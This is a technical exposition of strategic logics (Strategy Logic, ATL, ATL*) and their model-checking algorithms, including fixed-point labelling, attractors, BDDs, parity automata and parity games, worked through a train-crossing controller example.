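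In game logic, we can't fix the server's strategy and then let a client choose its own. This limitation doesn't matter in the train crossing example, where ∃∃ctr. ∀G∃F in_gate expresses that the controller has a strategy that always leaves the train a way to enter the gate. Once that strategy is fixed, only the train still has choices, so it alone selects among the remaining branches. If there were a second train, ∃F would assume that both trains cooperate.

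### Strategies with names

A formula needs a name for a strategy to mention it in several places. Counterfactual ATL, from 2005, has statements of the form "if agent i committed to strategy σ, φ would hold". But Ågotnes and colleagues point out that its names refer to strategies fixed by the model, and that no formula can use them to quantify over all of an agent's strategies.

Strategy Logic uses variables instead. Chatterjee, Henzinger and Piterman introduced it in 2007 for turn-based games with two players, and Mogavero, Murano and colleagues (2011), in *Reasoning About Strategies*, study a version for concurrent games with any number of agents. They write ⟨⟨x⟩⟩ and x for the quantifiers. To avoid confusion with coalitions, we can write ∃x and ∀x. The truth of a formula depends on a state and an assignment of strategies to variables and agents:

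- ∃x φ is true if φ is true for some strategy as the value of x, and ∀x φ if φ is true for every strategy.
- (a, x)φ is true if φ is true once agent a follows the strategy that x currently stands for.
- Temporal operators apply only when every agent has a strategy. The strategies then produce a single path, and X and U have their usual meaning along it. As evaluation moves along the path, each strategy continues from the history so far.

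An agent keeps its strategy until the formula gives it another. The two readings at q₁ become

∃x ∀y (ctr, x)(train, y) G(¬grant ∧ X grant),

which is false, and

∃x ∀y (ctr, x)(train, y) G(¬grant ∧ ∃z (ctr, z) X grant),

which is true. Two agents can also share a strategy, as in (a, x)(b, x), which strategy contexts do not allow.

The standard example of what this adds is Nash equilibrium. Let ψ₁ and ψ₂ be the goals of agents 1 and 2. An equilibrium exists if and only if the following is true:

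∃x ∃y ∀x′ ∀y′ [((1, x′)(2, y)ψ₁ → (1, x)(2, y)ψ₁) ∧ ((1, x)(2, y′)ψ₂ → (1, x)(2, y)ψ₂)].

The formula is true if there are strategies x and y with which neither agent misses a goal that it could reach by changing only its own strategy. It is false in the one-round matching game, where one agent wants p and the other ¬p, because whoever loses could have won by switching. At the crossing, it is true at q₀ even for the opposite goals F in_gate and G out_of_gate, because the controller denies every request and no change of the train's strategy would get it in.

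No ATL* formula can express in general that a Nash equilibrium exists. In the three-player example by Gutierrez and colleagues, merging two equivalent states eliminates the only Nash equilibria. The merger does not change what coalitions can force, so every ATL* formula keeps its truth value, whereas a formula expressing that an equilibrium exists would have to change from true to false.

### What the extra expressive power costs

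| Logic | What happens to earlier strategies at an inner strategy quantifier | Model checking |
|---|---|---|
| ATL* | all are dropped | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| Game logic | all are dropped, though path quantifiers keep them | 2EXPTIME-complete |
| IATL | all stay and cannot be changed | NP-hard, in Δ₂ᵖ |
| ATL with strategy contexts | they stay until replaced or released | k-EXPTIME-complete for k nested strategy quantifiers |
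| Strategy Logic | they stay until the agent gets another | non-elementary |
| SL[1G] | every agent gets a new one | 2EXPTIME-complete |

The complexity of model checking IATL is low partly because its strategies are memoryless and its formulas are limited to ATL syntax, for which model checking under the standard semantics takes only polynomial time. A correction at the start of the paper also limits the result to formulas in which only propositions are negated. Using memoryless strategies also lowers the complexity of model checking with strategy contexts, which Laroussinie and Markey found is then PSPACE-complete.

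In k-EXPTIME, the bound on the running time is a tower of k exponentials, so 3-EXPTIME has one more exponential than 2EXPTIME. Non-elementary means that no tower of fixed height is enough for all formulas. The algorithm of Mogavero and colleagues translates the formula into an automaton, which can grow exponentially each time the algorithm removes a strategy quantifier. They proved that no algorithm can avoid this growth in general. For a fixed formula, though, the running time is polynomial in the size of the model, so short specifications may remain manageable.

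SL[1G], the one-goal fragment, avoids the tower by restricting where quantifiers and bindings can occur. Each temporal goal has its own prefix, which quantifies over strategies and assigns one to every agent. This includes all of ATL* and some formulas beyond it. For three agents,

∃x ∀z ∃y (a, x)(b, y)(c, z) G ¬fail

allows b's strategy to depend on c's, while a has to choose without knowing either.

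A property that Mogavero and colleagues call elementariness keeps the complexity down. The action y takes after a given history can be chosen knowing only what x and z do after that same history, so an algorithm can choose actions step by step instead of choosing whole strategies. The equilibrium formula compares several goals that share strategies, so a strategy's role on one path may affect what it should do on another. This formula belongs to a larger fragment, SL[BG], for which Mogavero and colleagues could only show that the complexity of model checking lies between 2EXPTIME and non-elementary.

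The low model-checking complexity of SL[1G] comes with a limit on nested formulas. Every inner goal assigns new strategies to all agents, so an outer commitment ends there, as in ATL*. The fragment can express that a controller sticks to one strategy for a single temporal goal, but its syntax does not allow the server's requirement, in which each client chooses a strategy while the server keeps its own.

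Satisfiability is harder still. *Exact Complexity of the Satisfiability Problem for Strategy Logic* (Pshenitsyn, 2026) shows, with a proof generated by GPT models, that deciding whether a Strategy Logic formula has a model is exactly as hard as deciding which statements about natural numbers and sets of natural numbers are true. Therefore no algorithm can decide satisfiability, and no effective system of axioms for Strategy Logic can be complete.

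## Checking ATL formulas by repeated backward steps

In standard ATL, evaluating an inner coalition operator discards every earlier strategy, so the truth of the inner formula depends only on the current state. An algorithm can therefore compute the set of states where the inner formula is true, store it, and treat the formula as a proposition from then on.

### One backward step

Let Q be the set of all states and [φ] the set of states where φ is true. The algorithm needs only one operation that involves agents. For a coalition A and a set of states Z, Pre(A, Z) is the set of states where the members of A have actions that lead into Z whatever the other agents do. This operation handles the operator X directly, since [⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xφ] = Pre(A, [φ]).

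In a turn-based structure, Pre is easy to compute by hand. If a member of A owns q, then q is in Pre(A, Z) when at least one of its successors is in Z. Otherwise, all its successors have to be in Z. At the crossing, for example, Pre(ctr, {q₀, q₁, q₂}) = {q₀, q₁, q₃}. Both successors of q₀ are in {q₀, q₁, q₂}, all three of the controller's options at q₁ stay in that set, and at q₃ the controller can reopen the gate. State q₂ is excluded because the train may enter, which leads outside the set.

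G and U can concern any number of steps, but one can split off the first. Jamroga and Penczek give the equivalences

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ ↔ φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂) ↔ φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂)).

In terms of sets, [⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ] is a solution of Z = [φ] ∩ Pre(A, Z), and [⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂)] is a solution of Z = [φ₂] ∪ ([φ₁] ∩ Pre(A, Z)). Such solutions are called fixed points because applying the right-hand side leaves them unchanged. An equation can have several fixed points, and the correct one is the largest for G and the smallest for U.

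For ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate, the equation is Z = {q₃} ∪ Pre(train, Z), and it has three solutions: {q₂, q₃}, {q₀, q₂, q₃} and Q. The second contains q₀ only because the train can stay there forever, which keeps it in the set but never brings it to the crossing. Taking the smallest solution excludes this case. For G, the goal is to stay in the set forever, and a solution can be wrong by leaving out states. The equation for ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate has the solution {q₁}, where the controller delays forever, but this omits q₀, from which the controller can also keep the train out.

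### The labelling algorithm

The algorithm of Alur and colleagues computes [χ] for every subformula χ of the input φ, from the innermost outwards. In slightly simplified form:

```
for each subformula χ of φ, shortest first:
    χ = p:              [χ] := states labelled with p
    χ = ¬θ:             [χ] := Q \ [θ]
    χ = θ₁ ∨ θ₂:        [χ] := [θ₁] ∪ [θ₂]
    χ = ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xθ:        [χ] := Pre(A, [θ])
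    χ = ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gθ:        Z := [θ]
                        repeat
                            old := Z
                            Z := [θ] ∩ Pre(A, old)
                        until Z = old
                        [χ] := Z
    χ = ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(θ₁ U θ₂): Z := [θ₂]
                        repeat
                            old := Z
                            Z := [θ₂] ∪ ([θ₁] ∩ Pre(A, old))
                        until Z = old
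                        [χ] := Z
return [φ]
```

The loop for G only removes states from Z, and the loop for U only adds them, so with n states each loop stops after at most n changes. The release formula ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ R χ) needs one more loop, which only removes states, like the loop for G, and finds the largest Z with Z = [χ] ∩ ([φ] ∪ Pre(A, Z)).

Here are two runs on the train example:

| Round | ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G out_of_gate | ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate |
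|---|---|---|
| Start | {q₀, q₁, q₂} | {q₃} |
| 1 | {q₀, q₁} | {q₂, q₃} |
| 2 | {q₀, q₁}, stable | {q₂, q₃}, stable |

State q₂ drops out in the first run and joins in the second, in both cases because the train may enter from there. State q₁ doesn't join in the second, because the controller can deny the request.

Winning strategies follow from the sets. The controller wins from q₀ and q₁ by choosing any action that keeps the next state in {q₀, q₁}, so at q₁ it may deny or delay but must not grant. The train wins from q₂ by entering, and at q₃ it has already reached its goal.

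For F and U, staying in the final set is not always enough. In the run for ⟨⟨train, ctr⟩⟩F in_gate, the set grows from {q₃} to {q₂, q₃}, then to {q₁, q₂, q₃} and finally to Q. Every state is winning, but a train that stays at q₀ forever remains in Q and never reaches q₃. The coalition has to pick actions that lead to a state from an earlier round, by requesting at q₀, granting at q₁ and entering at q₂.

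The same procedure handles nested formulas. An example is ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩G⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate, the failed attempt to describe a policy that lets the train in. The inner formula is true in {q₂, q₃}, so the loop for G starts with that set. It removes q₂, because the train may give up its permission and return to q₀, and stops at {q₃}. The formula is therefore true only in q₃, where the train is already on the crossing and the controller can keep the gate closed forever.

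### Why choices from separate states fit together

The algorithm checks each state separately, but a strategy has to work along whole paths. For G, let Z be the final set. At each state in Z, φ is true and the coalition has a combination of actions that keeps the next state in Z. Since every member sees the current state, choosing one such combination for each state gives a joint strategy, and all paths in its outcome set stay in Z.

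The algorithm also misses no winning state. A state outside the starting set doesn't satisfy φ. If a state drops out later, then whatever the coalition does there, the others can respond so that the next state is one that had already dropped out or was never in the set. By repeating this, after finitely many steps they reach a state where φ is false.

For U, number each state by the round in which it joins, with 0 for the states in [φ₂]. From a state with a positive number, the coalition can force the next state to have a lower number, so it reaches φ₂ within that number of steps, and φ₁ is true until then. At a state that never joins, φ₂ is false. If φ₁ is also false there, the coalition has already failed. Otherwise, the others can always make the next state another one that never joins.

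These strategies use only the current state, and the arguments for the losing states work even against coalitions that remember the whole history. Perfect recall therefore never lets a coalition guarantee anything more in ATL, but it can in ATL*. At q₁, for example, the controller can enforce X request ∧ XX grant only by delaying once and then granting, which requires memory. Checking path formulas like this one requires automata to keep track of the past. The proof also fails if an agent cannot tell some states apart, because the agent must take the same action in all of them, and the best actions for the individual states may conflict.

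### From simultaneous choices to turns

As written, the loops compute Pre from scratch in every round. A single computation can take on the order of m steps, where m is the number of transitions, so n rounds can take n·m. Alur and colleagues reduce this to O(m), meaning at most a constant times m, by converting the structure into a turn-based game for two players:

1. Player 1 represents the coalition A. At a state q, player 1 picks a combination of actions for A, and the game moves to a new intermediate state that records q and this combination.
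2. Player 2 represents everyone else and picks a next state that is possible under that combination.

If A consists of robot 1 in the carriage example, player 1 chooses between "push" and "wait" at q₀. After "push", player 2 chooses between q₀ and q₁, and after "wait", between q₀ and q₂. The new game has 3 + 6 = 9 states and 6 + 12 = 18 transitions. In general, it has at most 2m states and at most 2m transitions.

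Player 2 sees the coalition's actions before responding but gains nothing from this, like the falsifier in the game about truth. However, each converted game is valid for only one coalition. In the one-round matching game, the version for agent 1 lets player 2 force a mismatch, which agent 2 cannot do in the original. An algorithm that checks ⟨⟨2⟩⟩X ¬p therefore has to build a separate game with agent 2 as player 1.

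The remaining step is to find the states from which a player can force a visit to a target set, which *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) calls the player's attractor. An algorithm can compute it in O(m) steps, as in *Linear Time Algorithm for Weak Parity Games* (2008), by keeping a count, for each of the opponent's states, of the successors not yet in the attractor. When a state joins the attractor, the algorithm goes back along its incoming transitions. It adds each predecessor owned by the player at once. For each predecessor owned by the opponent, it lowers the count by one and adds the state if the count reaches zero. The algorithm processes each transition only once.

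For φ₁ U φ₂, the target is [φ₂], and the algorithm adds other original states only if they satisfy φ₁. For Gφ, it computes player 2's attractor to the states where φ is false, and the coalition wins from all the remaining states. At the crossing, the train's attractor to q₃ is {q₂, q₃}, so the controller wins from {q₀, q₁}. This is why the sets in the two runs are complements.

A formula of length ℓ has at most ℓ subformulas, so the whole procedure takes O(m·ℓ) steps on an explicit model.

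### Harder than finding a path

ATL model checking is also P-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems in P. Every problem in P can be translated into it using only logarithmic memory. The definition limits memory because a translation allowed polynomial time could solve the original problem itself. P-complete problems probably cannot be solved in logarithmic memory or sped up dramatically by using many processors in parallel.

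The proof uses AND-OR graphs, which have two kinds of nodes. A player can force a visit to the target from an OR node if they can do so from some successor, and from an AND node if they can do so from every successor. Neil Immerman showed in 1981 that deciding whether the player can do this from a given node is P-hard. If agent 1 chooses the successor at OR nodes and agent 2 chooses it at AND nodes, this is the same as deciding whether ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F target is true at the given node. So model checking ATL is P-hard even for one short, fixed formula and turn-based models.

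CTL model checking has the same O(m·ℓ) bound, but for a fixed formula it needs only logarithmic memory if the algorithm may guess. To confirm ∃F target, the algorithm can guess a path one state at a time, remembering only the current state and the number of steps. Confirming ⟨⟨1⟩⟩F target takes more than one path, because agent 1's strategy must work whatever the other agent does.

The difficulty comes from repeating the backward step. Jamroga and Penczek describe a three-layer circuit that checks ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Xp for a proposition p, whatever the size of the model. But checking formulas with n nested copies of ⟨⟨1⟩⟩X is P-hard again, because n steps are enough to settle whether player 1 can force a visit to a target in a graph with n nodes, if the game stays at the target once it gets there.

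### Handling sets of states at once

The pseudocode works with whole sets, so a program does not have to list their members. If Boolean variables describe each state, a set of states is a Boolean function of those variables. If we number the states of the crossing in binary, from 00 for q₀ to 11 for q₃, the condition "the first bit is 0" describes the controller's winning set {q₀, q₁}. In a model with 40 variables, the same condition describes 2³⁹ states, about 550 billion.

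A binary decision diagram (BDD) stores such a function as a graph. Each inner node tests one variable and has one arrow for 0 and one for 1. The variables occur in the same order on every path, and identical parts are shared. For a given order, each function has only one such diagram, which makes it easy to check whether a loop has become stable. *Symbolic Model Checking: 10²⁰ States and Beyond* (Burch, Clarke and colleagues, 1992) replaced tables of states with symbolic representations of this kind.

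To adapt the method from CTL to ATL, one only has to change the backward step. _ATL*AS_ computes Pre(A, Z) for concurrent structures in four operations:

1. Find all transitions that lead out of Z.
2. Collect the pairs of a state and a combination of A's actions from which such a transition is possible.
3. Take the complement, which contains the safe pairs.
4. Keep every state that occurs in a safe pair.

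With A = {ctr} and Z = {q₀, q₁, q₂}, the unsafe pairs at the crossing are q₂ with the controller's only action and q₃ with "keep the gate closed". The states that appear in safe pairs are q₀, q₁ and q₃, as in the calculation by hand. The third operation must also exclude any pair whose action is unavailable at its state. Such a pair has no successors, so it would otherwise count as safe.

BDDs can make checking much faster. In one experiment, the tool checked whether a coalition can bring a counter to its maximum, on finite paths. The version with explicit tables took over 27 hours for a model with nearly 500,000 states, while the BDD version took less than 1.5 hours for one with over 3 million. A counter is a very regular system, though, and some functions have BDDs that grow exponentially with the number of variables, however the variables are ordered. MCMAS, an open-source model checker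 for multi-agent systems, also uses BDDs and supports ATL.

### A general language of fixed points

The alternating-time μ-calculus has no G or U. Its formulas contain propositions, Boolean connectives, ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X, variables for sets of states, and the operators μZ and νZ for the smallest and largest fixed points. The two loops of the algorithm become

- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩Gφ = νZ.(φ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩XZ)
- ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(φ₁ U φ₂) = μZ.(φ₂ ∨ (φ₁ ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩XZ)).

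Each variable must occur under an even number of negations. Enlarging Z then never makes the right-hand side smaller, so the least and greatest fixed points both exist. The rule excludes formulas such as μZ.¬Z, which is undefined because no set equals its own complement.

Fixed points can also depend on each other. The formula

νZ.μY.((request ∧ ⟨⟨train⟩⟩XZ) ∨ ⟨⟨train⟩⟩XY)

means that the train can make request true infinitely often. For a given Z, the inner fixed point contains the states from which the train can force a visit to a request state where it can also keep the next state in Z. The outer one removes states until the train can repeat this forever. The result is {q₀, q₁, q₂}. At q₂ the train gives up its permission so that it can ask again, whereas at q₃ the controller may never reopen the gate.

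Alur and colleagues proved that the calculus is more expressive than ATL*. For example, no ATL* formula is equivalent to νZ.(p ∧ ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X⟨⟨A⟩⟩XZ), which means that A can keep p true at every second state, starting with the current one. If smallest and largest fixed points do not depend on each other, model checking still takes O(m·ℓ) steps. If they alternate d times, the 2002 bound is O((m·ℓ)^(d+1)). *Quasipolynomial Computation of Nested Fixpoints* (2019) improves this to quasipolynomial time, where the exponent grows only like a power of the logarithm of the input size.

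Every ATL* formula has an equivalent in the calculus, but replacing ∃X with ⟨⟨A⟩⟩X in a translation from CTL* is not enough to find it. Such a translation may rely on ∃ distributing over "or", and ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ does not. No translation can be efficient for all formulas, because ATL* model checking would then take quasipolynomial time, and it is 2EXPTIME-complete.

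## Checking full ATL* with automata and games

The loops for G and U rely on splitting off the first step of a path. This is no help with GF request → GF grant, because the first state of a path has no effect on whether requests or grants occur infinitely often. The controller can enforce the formula from a state exactly when it can force the next state to be one from which it can enforce it, so the equation is just Z = Pre(ctr, Z). Two other formulas lead to the same equation, yet all three have different answers at the crossing:

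| Formula | True at |
|---|---|
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩(GF request → GF grant) | every state |
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩GF grant | no state |
| ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩GF in_gate | q₃ only |

The smallest solution of this equation is always the empty set and the largest is always Q, so neither is correct for the third formula. Nested fixed points can handle such formulas, but someone has to find the right nesting for each one, a step that automata make mechanical.

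### The procedure

To check ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, an algorithm can proceed as follows:

1. Evaluate the state formulas inside ψ, innermost first, and replace each by a new proposition that is true at the same states. What remains of ψ is an LTL formula.
2. Translate the LTL formula into a deterministic parity automaton.
3. Combine the automaton with the model, so that it reads the states of a path as they occur.
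4. Split each step into two moves. The coalition chooses its actions, and then the other agents choose theirs.
5. Solve the resulting parity game. The states from which the coalition wins are those where ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true.

The formula ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩(GF request → GF⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate) illustrates the first step. Its inner formula ⟨⟨train⟩⟩F in_gate is true at q₂ and q₃, so the algorithm labels these states with a new proposition p and continues with GF request → GF p. Najib proves that this replacement never changes the truth of ψ on a path. As in ATL, the replacement relies on inner operators discarding earlier strategies.

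### Parity automata

A parity automaton has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and each state has a number called its priority. The automaton reads a path one label at a time, where a label is the set of propositions true at a state of the model. In a deterministic automaton, the current state and the label determine the next state, so each path produces exactly one run. The automaton accepts the path if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often in the run is even.

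For GF request → GF grant, three automaton states are enough. We can name them after their priorities:

- After a label with grant, the automaton is in state 2.
- After a label with request but not grant, it is in state 1.
- After any other label, it is in state 0.

If there are infinitely many grants, the highest recurring priority is 2 and the automaton accepts. If there are infinitely many requests but only finitely many grants, the highest recurring priority is 1 and the automaton rejects. If requests and grants both eventually stop, only 0 recurs and the automaton accepts.

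*Lasso Games* (2026) uses the same convention for parity games, but other papers let the lowest recurring priority decide. Subtracting every priority from an even number at least as large as all of them converts between the two. Mixing conventions can reverse a verdict. In _ATL*AS_, an automaton accepts if the lowest recurring priority is odd, but the coalition wins the parity game if that priority is even. The construction copies the automaton's priorities into the game unchanged. Read literally, these definitions make the coalition win exactly when the path formula is false. Adding 1 to each priority in the game corrects this.

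### Why the automaton must not guess

A nondeterministic automaton may have several possible runs on a path, and it accepts if at least one of them succeeds. Such automata are often much smaller, but they can give the wrong answer in a game. Consider

GF request ∨ FG ¬request,

which is true on every path, so every coalition can enforce it. A nondeterministic automaton could begin by guessing which part of the disjunction will be true and then check only that part. In a game between the controller and the train, the controller would have to make this guess at the start. If it picked GF request, the train could stay at q₀ forever. If it picked FG ¬request, the train could request entry at every opportunity. The controller would lose, although the formula cannot be false.

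With a single agent, no other agent can make the automaton's guess wrong, so CTL* model checking can use nondeterministic automata and needs only polynomial memory.

### From the automaton to a game

A parity game is a turn-based game for two players on a finite graph in which every position has an owner and a priority. One player wins if the highest priority that occurs infinitely often is even, and the other wins if it is odd.

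In the game for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, the coalition's positions are pairs (q, s), where q is a state of the model and s is the automaton's state after reading the path up to and including q. The coalition picks a combination of actions α, which leads to the position (q, s, α). The other agents then choose their actions, and the model moves to a state q′. The automaton reads the label of q′ and moves to a state s′, so the next position is (q′, s′). The positions (q, s) and (q, s, α) have the priority of s.

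At the crossing, the label of the current state determines the automaton's state, so the game needs only the pairs (q₀, 0), (q₁, 1), (q₂, 2) and (q₃, 0). The controller has one action at q₀, three at q₁, one at q₂ and two at q₃, which gives seven intermediate positions. The game has 11 positions and 16 moves. Because the model is turn-based, we can leave out the intermediate positions and play directly on its four states, with priorities 0, 1, 2 and 0.

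### Solving the game at the crossing

Zielonka's algorithm solves parity games using attractors, the sets of positions from which a player can force a visit to a target. It starts with the highest priority and the player who benefits from it:

1. The highest priority is 2, at q₂, and it benefits the controller. The controller's attractor to q₂ is {q₁, q₂}, because it can grant a request at q₁. State q₀ is not in the attractor, since the train may stay there.
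2. Remove {q₁, q₂}. The remaining states, q₀ and q₃, both have priority 0, so the controller wins every play that stays among them.
3. The controller therefore wins from all four states. If a play visits {q₁, q₂} infinitely often, the controller grants infinitely many requests and priority 2 recurs. Otherwise, the play eventually stays in {q₀, q₃}, where only priority 0 occurs.

The winning strategy is to grant every request. At q₃ the controller may do either.

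For ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩GF grant, the automaton gives priority 2 to labels with grant and 1 to all others. The controller's attractor is again {q₁, q₂}, but q₀ and q₃ now have priority 1, so the train wins every play that stays in these two states. The train's attractor to {q₀, q₃} also contains q₂, where the train can give up its permission. In the remaining state, q₁, the controller can delay forever, but q₁ also has priority 1. The train therefore wins from every state, so the formula is false in all of them.

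The algorithm removes the attractor to the highest priority and solves the smaller game that remains. If the opponent wins from some positions in that smaller game, the algorithm removes the opponent's attractor to them and solves the game that is left. The number of recursive calls can grow exponentially with the number of priorities.

### The automaton's state as memory

*Lasso Games* notes that parity games are positionally determined, meaning that from every position one of the players has a winning strategy that depends only on the current position. In the game for ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ, the position includes the automaton's state, so in the original model the coalition has to remember that state but nothing else about the past.

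An example is X request ∧ XX grant, which the controller can enforce at q₁ only by delaying once and then granting. In the game, the two visits to q₁ are different positions:

| Model state | Automaton's state | Winning action | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|
| q₁ | one label read | delay | q₁, two labels read |
| q₁ | two labels read, request in the second | grant | q₂, success |

Any other action leads to a failure state with priority 1. The success state has priority 0. Once the automaton enters either state, it never leaves.

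Najib's warehouse robots need memory to serve both loading bays infinitely often. Without memory, if they always choose the same bay at the staging point, the other traffic can keep the aisle clear, and they will serve only that bay. If they choose different bays from each other there, they always end up in the recovery state, where their actions are also fixed and can serve at most one bay. Remembering which bay they served last is enough to let them alternate between the two.

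Finite memory is therefore enough for ATL*, even though the definition allows strategies that depend on the whole history. Alur and colleagues point out that finite-memory strategies can be implemented as controllers, since each is a finite machine that can run alongside the system.

### An extra position that changes the meaning of X

The game has two positions for every step of the model. This was harmless in the conversion for ATL, because the algorithm used the conversion only for G and U and computed X directly with Pre. Najib warns that the extra positions can change the truth of ATL* formulas that contain X.

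The usual conversion gives the intermediate position the same label as the state before it. A path q₂, q₃, … then becomes q₂, q₂, q₃, q₃, … as far as labels are concerned. If the automaton reads every position, X refers to the copy of the current state instead of the next state. This can cause errors in both directions:

- ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X out_of_gate is false at q₂ because the train may enter, but it would come out true because the train is still outside in the copy of q₂.
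- ⟨⟨ctr⟩⟩X grant is true at q₁, but it would come out false because grant is false in the copy of q₁.

LTL formulas without X are unaffected, because repeating each state a finite number of times never changes their truth value.

Najib solves this by advancing the automaton only once per round. It keeps its state while the coalition moves and reads one label when the others reply. Both positions of a round have the same priority, so the highest priority that recurs is the same as in a run on the original path. The construction in _ATL*AS_ also updates the automaton only after the reply.

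Najib proves that strategies carry over between the game and the model in both directions. To turn a strategy for the game into a joint strategy for the model, the coalition has to know which intermediate positions the game would have visited. The model's history does not list these positions, but they record only the coalition's own choices, which the members can work out from their strategy. A coalition that uses m memory states in the game needs at most m × n memory states in the model, where n is the number of automaton states.

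### Where the two exponentials arise

An LTL formula of length ℓ can be translated into a deterministic parity automaton with at most 2^(2^O(ℓ)) states and 2^O(ℓ) priorities. The usual translation first builds a nondeterministic automaton whose states record which subformulas have to be true from now on. A set of ℓ subformulas has 2^ℓ subsets, which accounts for the first exponential. The deterministic automaton then has to track sets of these states and some information about their order, which adds the second exponential.

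The second exponential is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose a system writes many blocks of n bits, then a marker, and then one more block. An LTL formula of length about n² can state that the last block also occurred before the marker:

- A nondeterministic automaton can guess which earlier block will match and remember only its n bits, so it needs about 2ⁿ states.
- A deterministic automaton has to remember the whole set of blocks seen so far. There are 2ⁿ possible blocks and therefore 2^(2ⁿ) such sets.

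For n = 3 there are 8 blocks and 256 sets. For n = 5 there are 32 blocks and over 4 billion sets.

Let N be the number of automaton states, d the number of priorities and m the number of transitions in the model. The game has at most 2mN positions, and simple algorithms solve it in (mN)^O(d) steps. Inserting the bounds for N and d gives

m^(2^O(ℓ)) · 2^(2^O(ℓ)).

The second factor is still only doubly exponential even though d appears in the exponent, because multiplying 2^O(ℓ) by 2^O(ℓ) gives 2^O(ℓ) again. Solving one game evaluates one coalition operator at all states of the model, and a formula contains at most ℓ such operators, so the whole procedure also takes doubly exponential time.

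If the formula is fixed, N and d are constants, so the time is polynomial in m, though these constants may be enormous.

Many useful formulas, however, have small automata. GF request → GF grant belongs to a fragment of LTL called GR(1), whose formulas have the form

(GF a₁ ∧ … ∧ GF aᵢ) → (GF g₁ ∧ … ∧ GF gⱼ),

where the a's and g's contain no temporal operators. One counter can go through the assumptions in turn and another through the guarantees. The automaton has priority 2 whenever the second counter completes a round, 1 whenever only the first does, and 0 otherwise. It needs roughly i · j states and the same three priorities as the automaton for requests and grants.

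Alur and colleagues use a similar counter for fair scheduling. In a model with k agents, one of them the scheduler, the counter waits for the scheduler to pick agent 1, then agent 2, and so on up to agent k − 1. It then sets a proposition *done* to true and restarts. The scheduler picks every agent infinitely often if and only if GF done is true, so a fair version of ⟨⟨A⟩⟩F p is ⟨⟨A⟩⟩(GF done → F p). Checking ATL under this kind of fairness takes O(n · m · k² · ℓ) steps, where n is the number of states in the model.

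### The original proof with trees

Alur and colleagues first proved the upper bound with automata that read infinite trees. The outcome set of a joint strategy forms a tree of histories, so ⟨⟨A⟩⟩ψ is true at q if and only if there is a tree that meets two conditions:

- It is the outcome tree of some joint strategy of A from q. At every node, one combination of actions for A has to produce exactly the children that the node has.
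- Every infinite branch satisfies ψ.

One tree automaton checks the first condition, and another checks the second by running a deterministic automaton for ψ down every branch. Determinism is necessary here too, because branches share their beginnings, and a nondeterministic choice made on the shared part might work for one branch but not another. Combining the two tree automata gives a third, and the formula is true at q if and only if this automaton accepts at least one tree.

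Deciding whether a tree automaton accepts any tree amounts to solving a game. One player picks the automaton's transitions, and the other picks a branch and tries to show that it violates the acceptance condition. *Attractors Is All You Need* (2025) notes that, for automata with a parity condition, this problem and solving parity games reduce to each other in polynomial time. The two proofs are therefore more similar than they seem. Building the game directly is more convenient for a tool.

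### Why no algorithm can avoid the double exponential

The lower bound comes from LTL realizability, where an environment sets some propositions in each round and a system responds by setting the others. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that this problem is 2EXPTIME-complete.

A formula ψ is realizable exactly when ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩ψ holds in a model that allows all inputs and outputs. But with k propositions, a model with one state for each combination of truth values has 2ᵏ states and takes exponential time to write down, so a polynomial-time reduction has to use a smaller model.

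One way is to set the propositions one after another. The model has a state (i, b) for each i from 1 to k and each b ∈ {0, 1}, in which proposition i has just received the value b. At each step, whoever controls the next proposition chooses its value. The environment's propositions come first, and a new round begins after proposition k. This turn-based model has only 2k states and 4k transitions.

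The formula has to change accordingly. Let *one* be true at the states with b = 1 and *start* at the states with i = 1. Then

- proposition i becomes *one* with i − 1 copies of X in front of it,
- each X becomes k copies of X, and
- φ₁ U φ₂ becomes (start → φ₁′) U (start ∧ φ₂′), where φ₁′ and φ₂′ are the rewritten parts.

The new formula ψ′ is at most about k times as long as ψ. The system can realize ψ if and only if ⟨⟨sys⟩⟩Xψ′ is true at (k, 0), where the next step starts a new round. So ATL* model checking is at least as hard as realizability, even for turn-based models with two agents.

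Realizability is so hard because short formulas can describe very long computations. With n bits, a formula can number 2ⁿ memory cells. It can then require the system to write out a computation that uses all of them, cell by cell, while the environment makes some of the computation's choices. The environment may challenge any cell just after the system writes it, and the formula then requires that the cell follow from the previous step. The system does not know in advance which cell the environment will challenge, so it has to write all of them correctly.

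### Faster algorithms for parity games

Better algorithms for parity games would not improve the worst-case complexity of ATL* model checking, but they would help with fixed formulas and small automata. In 1991, E. Allen Emerson and Charanjit Jutla asked whether parity games can be solved in polynomial time. Deciding whether a given player wins is in NP because a positional winning strategy is short evidence of a win. To verify it, one fixes the strategy and checks that no reachable cycle has a highest priority that favours the opponent. The opponent's positional strategies can likewise serve as evidence that the player does not win, so the problem is also in coNP. Few natural problems are known to be in both classes without having a known polynomial-time algorithm.

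The difficulty is that the winner depends on which priorities occur infinitely often. If the winner depended only on the highest priority that occurs at any point, computing attractors would solve the game in polynomial time.

In 2017, Cristian Calude and colleagues found the first quasipolynomial algorithm for parity games. It reduces the exponent in the running time from about d to about log d. For ATL*, where d is at most 2^O(ℓ), the degree of the polynomial in the model's size then grows linearly with ℓ instead of exponentially. _ATL*AS_ uses a later algorithm of this type that works on symbolic sets of positions.

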